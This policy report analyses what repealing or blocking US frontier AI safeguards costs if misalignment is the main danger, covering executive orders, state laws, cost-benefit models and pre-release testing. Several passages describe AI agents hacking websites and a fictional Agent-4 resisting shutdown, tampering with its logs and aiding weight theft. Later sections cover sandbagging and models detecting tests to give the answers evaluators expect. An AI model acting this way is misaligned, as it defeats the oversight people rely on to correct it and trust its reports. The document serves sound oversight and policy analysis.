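# What Competitiveness-Driven AI Deregulation Costs If Misalignment Is the Main Danger

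## Two views of the main danger, and the rules being cut

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, executive orders and programmes through which governments oversee the companies that train the most capable AI models. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first federal version in the United States, the European Union enacted a broader AI Act in 2024, and three US states have since passed their own laws. President Donald Trump's administration withdrew the federal order in January 2025 and has opposed the state laws. Its main argument is that safety rules hold American developers back while China catches up. Competitiveness-driven deregulation means repealing, blocking, weakening or declining to pass safety rules in order to keep pace with a rival.

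The five safeguards at stake are pre-release testing of models, reporting of serious incidents to the government, legal protection for employees who report dangers, government access to information about training and internal use, and the government's own technical expertise. The harm from losing them depends heavily on what one considers the main danger.

### Misalignment and the binding risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, a system does what a malicious person asks. Milder forms of misalignment have already occurred outside the laboratory. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes two cases involving agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. One swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another broke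 into a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for the agents. These cases show that a leading company can lose control of what its agents do in a particular run, but not that a model can hold a hidden aim for months and work towards it, which the more alarming forecasts assume.

A binding risk is the danger that decides the outcome. The term comes from economics, where a constraint binds if relaxing it changes the result. For example, a bakery with flour for 100 loaves a day and oven time for 60 bakes 60 loaves. Oven time is the binding constraint, because more of it would raise output and more flour would not. If the owner doubles the oven time, the bakery could bake 120 loaves but has flour for only 100, so flour becomes the binding constraint.

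Halving the larger of two risks does more good than halving the smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that developers lose control of their systems and a separate 2% chance that a hostile state does comparable harm with a decisive lead in AI. The chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 78%. Halving the first risk raises that to 88%, while halving the second raises it to only 79%. If the two numbers were swapped, reducing the risk from a hostile state would matter more. This calculation treats the two risks as independent, which they probably are not, because a government that rushes its developers to reduce the second risk may increase the first.

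### Rivalry scenarios and misalignment scenarios

Nobody has data on how a contest over superhuman AI would go, so think tanks and forecasters write scenarios. Most are either rivalry scenarios, in which the main danger is that a hostile state gains decisive AI capabilities first, or misalignment scenarios, in which the main danger is that developers lose control of their own systems.

Both families appear in *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office hosted the workshop, with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. The scenarios vary in how fast capabilities grow, how many developers are at the frontier, and how reliably humans can control the systems. Three involve artificial superintelligence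 (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. In "hypercompetition", two or more actors have superintelligences that they can control, and the danger is a very fast war. In "hyperpower", a single actor has one, and the danger is global tyranny. In "rogue ASI", nobody can control the system, and the danger is to humanity's existence.

The first two differ from the third in a technical assumption about whether the system can be controlled. A reader who expects control to work will worry much more about who holds the system than a reader who doubts it. Much of the disagreement over AI rules stems from this assumption, although the participants often frame it as a dispute about China or red tape.

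A well-known misalignment scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human and has its own aims. In one ending, the company keeps going because it fears falling behind China, and its AI eventually takes over. In the other, the company discovers the misalignment and shuts Agent-4 down.

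A later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two assumptions: three American companies are within a month of one another, and Agent-4 resists its shutdown. All five safeguards appear in the plot. A model from one company removes a rarely used check from hospital software, knowing the risk, and four patients die. Congress responds with a law that gives the Department of Energy access to model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. An employee leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment to the *New York Times*. The government then oversees an examination of the leading models, but its staff cannot do the work and must rely on the AIs to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its logs, and the results are ambiguous.

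A story of this kind can show how a safeguard might work or fail, but not how often, since the writers choose what happens. The AI Futures Project also says that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median forecast, when it published the original.

### Why the same rule can be a burden and a protection

A rule might require every developer to give outside testers 30 days with a new model before releasing it. In a rivalry scenario, the model does what its owners want, so the testers find little that matters and the delay only gives the rival an extra month. In a misalignment scenario, that month may be the last chance for anyone outside the company to discover a hidden aim while the model is still contained. Being first is worth little in that scenario, because the winner of the race loses control of the model.

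The size of the burden depends on details that are often missing from the general argument. In the AI Futures Project's variant, the leading American company starts one month ahead of its domestic competitors and more than six months ahead of the leading Chinese company. A 30-day rule that applied only to the leading American company would erase its domestic lead. If the rule applied to all American companies, it would not change their order and would use up at most a sixth of the lead over China, or less if the companies kept training during the tests.

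Both dangers can also be real at once. In the same story, Chinese hackers steal Agent-4's weights, and they succeed because Agent-4 lets them. The theft is a loss in the rivalry and also lets a misaligned system escape. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for RAND, an American policy research institute, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things that depend on each other: conditions in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough stability among competing powers to build those conditions. If they are right, asking which danger is real is less useful than asking which is more pressing now, and whether a given rule reduces one while worsening the other.

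### US policy from January 2025 to December 2026

Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed a replacement aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In a later order he described the revocation as ending an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

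Attention then moved to preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, still recommended that agencies weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award money, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for better evaluations of them, so the administration did not deny the danger but wanted to address it without binding rules.

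The next attempt was the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 11 December 2025 as Executive Order 14365. A president cannot strike down a state law by order, so the document works indirectly. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws, it sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and ties some federal money, including broadband grants, to states' compliance.

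On 20 March 2026 the White House followed with a four-page framework asking Congress to override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI and to keep states from regulating AI development at all. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a hostile but careful legal commentary, points out that the phrase comes from constitutional law, where courts weigh a state law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. The framework omits this weighing, so a court applying it would count what a safety rule costs developers without considering what the rule protects against. That omission does little harm if rivalry is the main danger, but if misalignment is, it excludes the most important consideration. The framework also offered no federal testing of frontier models in exchange.

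Meanwhile, the White House lobbied the states directly. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager used a hearing on 24 March to promote a bill covering both frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he backed an amendment that removed the frontier rules but kept the chatbot rules. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband money. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* lists Nebraska, Florida and Utah as other states where frontier bills stalled or changed under federal pressure. Child-safety rules went ahead because the December order exempts them.

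The White House partly changed course after Anthropic, a leading American developer, made a restricted release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered government review of such models before release, then settled in June for an order that made the review voluntary. It also barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the change in the policy debate remarkable after months of officials dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. But officials were alarmed by what attackers or foreign states might do with Mythos, and a ban on foreign users addresses that worry without reducing the danger from a model with aims of its own.

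Policy addressed misalignment more directly after the Hugging Face hack. At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that includes controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the 31st. The pledge remains voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

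Congress has produced many drafts but no statute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026 and none had reached the House floor. Several proposals from that period paired new federal duties with preemption. The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, and a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also have displaced state AI laws. On 4 December three major frontier bills were pending: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the last still a discussion draft. None preempts stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, regard as a striking change in what is politically acceptable.

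Like the United States, the European Union and Britain have hesitated to regulate AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The British government took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but has not passed a bill.

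### The three state laws

With no federal statute in place, the binding American rules for frontier developers are those of California, New York and Illinois.

| Law | Signed | In force | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Protects employees who report catastrophic risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Makes large developers register with the state |
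| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Requires a yearly audit by an independent outside party |

All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only very large training runs reach. In California and New York, the count also includes later modifications of a model. Both states place the heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at universities.

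The laws directly address misalignment. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* gives the definition of catastrophic risk that the two states share: a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious misconduct without meaningful human intervention, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

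California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". New York's maximum is $3 million for repeat violations. Fines this small are unlikely to decide a race with China or to deter a company that has strong reasons to break the rules.

Lawyers disagree on whether the three laws create the inconsistent rules that preemption is meant to fix. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as largely harmonised and as a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. The second reading fits the frontier laws better because their core duties match, and a company that meets the strictest version of each duty also meets the others. Preemption would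 therefore remove something close to a single national rule.

### Repealed, blocked, weakened, never passed

How a safeguard is lost affects how one should count the loss. Executive Order 14110 was in force until the government repealed it. Tennessee's frontier provisions were blocked, meaning that one authority stopped another from making or enforcing a rule. Preemption by Congress would block all three state laws at once.

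Some rules survive in weakened form. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation of models, but the requirement was dropped before the bill was signed. California's SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025, but the final text left it out. CSIS attributes the New York change to fierce opposition and the California one to a lack of agreement, so it would be wrong to attribute either to fear of China without further evidence. The last kind of loss is a rule that never passed, such as the British bill or a federal testing requirement.

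This last kind is larger than the word "deregulation" suggests, because several of the five safeguards were never binding federal law. Federal testing of models has relied on agreements that companies could decline. No federal statute requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, and none is written specifically to protect their employees who report dangers. Part of the loss is therefore protection that was never enacted. Estimating it means comparing the present with a law that Congress might plausibly have passed, which is less firm than a comparison with a law that existed. The states offer some guide, since CSIS found that the heaviest proposals failed there and those close to existing industry practice became law. Judging by that record, the realistic alternative for most of this period was something like a national version of SB 53, perhaps with Illinois's audits added, and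 well short of a licence for every model. The bills of December 2026 go further, and if one of them passes, the estimate of the missing protection will have to rise.

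## How the loss of a safeguard leads to harm

A safeguard helps people notice a dangerous model and stop it. For that to happen, there must be a warning sign, someone must see it and tell a person with the power to act, and that person must act in time. Suppose an agent working inside an AI company starts deleting entries from its own activity logs. An engineer has to notice the gaps and tell an executive or official, who has to suspend the agent before it copies itself elsewhere.

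The five safeguards support different links of this chain. Pre-deployment evaluation can both produce a warning sign and reveal it, because testers put a model in situations that may provoke bad behaviour and watch what it does. Government access to information on training and internal use gives more people a chance to see a sign. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection help that information get outside the company, and government expertise allows an official to understand it and choose a response.

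If each of the four links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If one link never holds, the other three are useless. In the AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs, the chain fails at the last link because officials cannot examine the models themselves.

### The value of one safeguard

The value of a single safeguard, V, is the harm it prevents minus its costs:

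V = m·s·a·L − (1 − m)·f·c − k

m is the chance that the model is dangerously misaligned, s is the chance that the safeguard detects this, and a is the chance that detection leads to timely correction. The first two links of the chain determine s, and the last two determine a. L is the loss that a correction avoids. The second term covers false alarms, where f is how often the safeguard raises one about a safe model and c is the loss from each one, mostly from delay. k is the cost of running the safeguard.

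This example uses illustrative values, not estimates: m = 0.05, s = 0.4, a = 0.5, L = 100, f = 0.1, c = 2 and k = 0.05, with L, c and k in billions of dollars. The first term is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.00. False alarms cost 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19. Subtracting that and the running cost of 0.05 from the first term gives V = 0.76.

| Change to the example | V |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Detection rarely leads to correction (a = 0.1) | −0.04 |
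| A false alarm costs five times as much (c = 10) | 0.00 |
| The avoided loss is ten times as large (L = 1,000) | 9.76 |

A good test has negative value if hardly anyone acts on the results. Rivalry affects V mainly by raising c, because a month's delay does more damage when a competitor is close behind. L needs the most care, because setting it at the value of human survival can justify almost any safeguard, however poor. A large L is therefore a weak argument for choosing one rule over another. The break-even probability is the value of m at which V is zero, and it determines how the balance changes between scenarios.

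The formula omits two effects on behaviour. Developers may take more care when they expect someone to check their work, which raises V. They may also give a model that passes a test more freedom than they would give an untested one, which lowers V if the test missed a problem.

### Valuing safeguards together

If two checks each catch 40% of dangerous models and fail independently, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so they catch 64% rather than 80%. If they fail on the same models, they still miss 60%, and the second check adds cost without catching any more.

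Adding up five separate estimates of the damage from repeals can understate or overstate the total. With two independent checks, s is 0.64 and the benefit term in the example rises from 1.0 to 1.6. Repealing one check loses 0.6 of benefit, and repealing the other afterwards loses 1.0. A government that estimated each loss as if the other check stayed in place would count a total of 1.2, but the true loss is 1.6. Separate estimates overstate the damage when the safeguards support different links. If a test finds the danger and only a reporting rule brings it to someone who can act, losing either one loses the full 1.0, and losing both loses no more than that.

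Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of combining protections depends on whether they fail independently. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They also compare seven techniques for aligning models against seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheap techniques in common use, such as training on human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. A model that pretends to be aligned from early in training could defeat all but two of the seven. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is theoretical, and it covers training methods, not laws.

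The best way to judge whether legal checks would fail together is to look at where each gets its information. A safety framework is the developer's description of its own practice. An incident report usually draws on the developer's logs, an auditor reads documents that the developer supplies, and an official who asks about internal use gets the developer's answer. Because all four depend on the developer, together they may catch little more than one would alone. They can all fail at once if the company conceals a problem, or if it is honest but mistaken, for instance because a model has tampered with the logs, as Agent-4 does in the story.

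An employee who can speak without the company's permission can help expose what the company conceals, but is less likely to catch a mistake the company has missed, because the employee reads the same logs. Outside testers with direct access to the model can help with both problems if they choose their own tests and the developer gives them the same model it uses. Victims of an intrusion are another independent source of evidence because the traces are on their own servers. A safeguard that looks weak by itself may therefore be worth keeping because it fails in different cases from the others.

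### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The formula describes one decision at one moment, so it leaves out what people may learn later, which matters most when they cannot undo a choice. Two economics papers set out the basic argument. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A city cannot get an old forest back after building a road through it. If people are likely to learn more about the forest's worth over time, keeping it has a value beyond this year's benefits, because the city can still build the road later.

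The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing brings a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5%. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 8. If the developer learns nothing in that year and publishes anyway, waiting is worth 2.6, less than publishing now. If the developer learns whether the model is safe and publishes only a safe one, waiting is worth 0.95 × 8, or 7.6. The difference of 5.0 between 7.6 and 2.6 is the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use new information before taking an irreversible step.

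Henry proved that decision makers who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Later economists found that this does not always hold when the decision is how much to do rather than whether to act, and the benefits are not proportional to the amount done.

However, waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish the value of the information from the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. If a year's delay cut the gain from 10 to 4 rather than 8, waiting would be worth 3.8 even with perfect information, and the developer should publish at once. Arrow and Fisher had already accepted that irreversibility counts against an action but does not rule it out. Fisher and Hanemann also treat quasi-option value as a correction to an analysis that leaves out later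 choices, so adding it to one that already includes them would count it twice.

Delay creates the value only under certain conditions. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance will remain. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of how firms adopt AI, adds from earlier work on investment that there must be a credible right to choose later and a real decision to make. Of the five safeguards, tests, reports and access produce the information, and legal authority and skilled staff make it possible to act on it. A government without them can wait for years and learn little, or be unable to stop anything even if it learns a great deal.

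The size of the effect is an open question. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value was positive but mattered much less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. For AI, the size will depend on the decision. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it may be unable to recover a model that has escaped. A government can reinstate a safeguard it has repealed, but the skills behind it are slow to rebuild.

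### Learning about AI by waiting and by using it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

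In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, after 20 years on average if it does, and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while the long-run benefits are so large that a delay sacrifices relatively little. The opposite holds for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The 40-year figure is not a forecast, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution with their conclusions.

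Misalignment weakens the assumption that a lack of reported problems is a sign of safety. A model with a hidden aim may behave well for years, so a period without reported problems is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed one. The safeguard in the earlier example detects 40% of misaligned models and raises false alarms about 10% of safe ones. If it raises no alarm, the chance of misalignment falls from 5% to about 3.4%. Without any means of detection, the chance stays at 5% no matter how long the model goes without a reported problem.

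The strongest economic case for speed starts from a different view of learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, and are more likely to discover them when more people use it. Suppose that each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 5, with a 25% chance that it is harmful. Using it for one period then loses 0.25 on average. But full use reveals whether the harm is real, and if adoption is reversible, society can stop when it is. With the next period counted at 90% of its value, continuing only if AI is harmless adds 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, for a total gain of 0.425. If full adoption is irreversible, the same numbers give a loss of 0.475.

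Gans concludes that the chance to learn from using AI favours faster adoption when society can reverse it. When society cannot, optimists should slow down, while pessimists may still want some early use to learn from it. He is mainly concerned with familiar harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, for which wide use is often the only realistic test. His argument also depends on the regulator learning of the harm. Incident reporting and protection for employees provide that information, so a government that adopts Gans's case for speed has more reason to keep them.

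A small amount of use can sometimes be enough to learn from. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a few exploratory wells can show whether a field is worth developing. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing a model in a contained setting, although a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently outside the test.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting and learning by use. They favour a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. Under their assumptions, this cap gives the best worst-case result whatever the company privately knows. However, the regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and it can adjust the cap only in response to what it learns.

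### When lost time is irreversible too

None of these models includes a rival state, which is a serious gap because the argument for deregulation is about competing with one. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. Pollution may do lasting damage, which favours acting early, but a power company cannot recover the money it spends on pollution controls, which favours waiting before imposing them. The lead that a country gives up while it tests its AI models may also be unrecoverable, which would favour waiting before requiring the tests.

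A small risk of this sort can change which choice is better. In the example of the published weights, waiting was worth 7.6 and publishing at once was worth 4.5. If the year's delay also created a 4% chance that a hostile state would gain a decisive lead, with a loss of 100, waiting would be worth 3.6. Any chance above 3.1% would make immediate publication the better choice. Irreversibility alone cannot settle the dispute, because both sides can appeal to it.

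*Regulatory real options*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah, extends the point to regulation. It argues that governments rarely repeal rules, so a government that waits before regulating also keeps an option open. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67% of US regulations have never been updated. That figure does not show that the government was unable to change them, and Executive Order 14110, which covered frontier AI, is a clear counterexample because it lasted less than 15 months. A statute would be harder to remove, which is a good reason to give it an expiry date or a scheduled review.

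The reply about lost time is strongest if the lead is decisive and the delay is long enough to lose it. An ordinary lead can change hands more than once, and a country that falls behind by a month may catch up. The reply also applies more to testing before release than to the other four safeguards, because only testing routinely delays a model. Incident reports, employee protections, government questions and skilled officials take up staff time, but they usually delay a release only when they lead to an alarm, true or false. For testing, the reply's strength depends largely on how long the tests take and what they can find.

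## Testing models before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Developers run most of these tests, and governments and independent organisations repeat some and add their own.

### From access to the decision on release

The developer gives testers a version of the model close to the one it plans to release, and the kind of access they get limits what they can find. Testers who have only the public chat interface see what an ordinary user would see. If the developer switches off the model's protections, testers can learn what it would do for someone who had bypassed them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had access to Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, with its protections off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

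The next step is to test what the model can do. Testers might ask it to break into a practice network or answer laboratory questions that normally need a trained biologist, then compare its score with human experts' scores. They have to try hard to get a good performance, because a low score may only mean that they gave the model poor tools or instructions. These tests mainly concern misuse, since they show how much help a malicious person could get. Testers also try to persuade the model to fulfill requests it should refuse, which tests only its protection against misuse. But some abilities matter for both misuse and misalignment, since a model that can hack well is useful to a criminal and is also harder to contain if it has aims of its own.

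Tests of behaviour look for misalignment directly, by checking what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Testers might set a programming task that has no honest solution, or give the model a goal that it could reach faster by ignoring a rule, and watch whether it cheats, lies or works around its controls. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats audits of this kind as one part of oversight, along with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. A model can also distort tests of ability by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. It may then look too weak to be dangerous.

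The balance between the two kinds of test varies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people as the institute's main areas. Autonomous behaviour is closest to misalignment, and most of the others concern what people might do with a model.

The testers then write a report, usually for the developer first, and the developer may publish a summary when it releases the model. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, delay it or add protections. After a finding about misuse, the developer can often add protections quickly, for example by blocking certain requests or limiting the model to vetted customers. Misalignment is harder to fix because the problem is in the model itself. The developer can retrain the model, restrict what it can access or monitor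 it more closely, but retraining takes time and may only teach the model to pass the test it failed.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has voluntary agreements with the main developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the focus as national security, particularly cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The agreements gave the government early knowledge of models but no power to stop a release.

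Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second route. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability within 60 days and to set a threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold, called a "covered frontier model", may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the wait for public release can exceed 30 days, because release normally comes after the partner phase. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

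The government clearly weakened a safeguard for the sake of competitiveness when it shortened the window. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign a version whose only other substantive difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, was a 90-day window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he said it could have hurt American competitiveness. A source told Axios that his adviser David Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Companies also feared that 90 days would delay their products or prevent them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, according to The Washington Times (2026). The objection about sharing matters if misalignment is the main danger, because an American window that shut out the British institute could reduce the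 total amount of testing.

Within weeks the government was holding back models anyway. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them to comply with the ban on foreign users. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, and Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to a small group. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint about the process: "No law. No process. No oversight."

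Commentators who disagree about much else describe the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". A White House official denied this to CNBC, but CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the government choosing who gets access. The legal basis is also weak. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

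Outsiders cannot check how well the testing works. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement to do so, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money. CAISSI's independence is also in doubt because its staff have been reporting informally to a White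 House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

For misalignment, the choice of benchmark matters more than the secrecy. A threshold for hacking ability flags models that are good at hacking, whether or not they have aims of their own, and misses a deceptive model that is mediocre at it. A month of cyber tests also reveals little about how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. The summer's restrictions therefore caused much of the delay that opponents of regulation complain about but yielded little information about misalignment. Even the cybersecurity argument for them was disputed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that were absent from other public models, including Chinese ones.

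NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, arguing that the order builds the measuring tool a mandatory regime would need. That is plausible for cyber attacks, but a regime for misalignment would need a different tool, and nobody has a comparably good one. For now, misalignment is left to the companies' September accord with the White House. Stan reports that the companies have set January dates under the accord for control standards and board reviews.

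### Approval before release, and the European duties

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace this improvised system with a legal one. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test it. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm inside the company before it is released.

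The European Union imposes duties on AI developers without requiring them to get a licence. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. On paper, the EU's rules call for tests of misalignment more directly than the American federal arrangements do.

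| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary agreements | Developer and CAISSI | Developer |
| EO 14409 | National security agencies, for hacking ability | Developer on paper, with heavy government pressure in summer 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | Government |
| EU AI Act | Developer, often with outside evaluators under the code | Developer, though the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |

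Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can release a model unless someone objects effectively, whereas a licence requirement blocks release until someone approves it. In the formula for a safeguard's value, requiring approval raises *a*, the chance that detection leads to timely correction. If it raised *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the earlier example, the benefit would rise from $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion without any improvement in the tests. Licensing also increases the cost of false alarms and of delays by officials.

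### Models that recognise tests

All these arrangements rely on a model behaving in a test much as it will afterwards. But a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability by asking models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92.

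That model is now more than a year old. In December 2026 OpenAI said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a test environment can reveal that it is a test, so testers usually try to make the environment more realistic. Recognising a test does not prove bad intent, because a model might just be treating an obviously artificial task as artificial. But testers cannot easily distinguish such a model from one that behaves well only because it is being watched.

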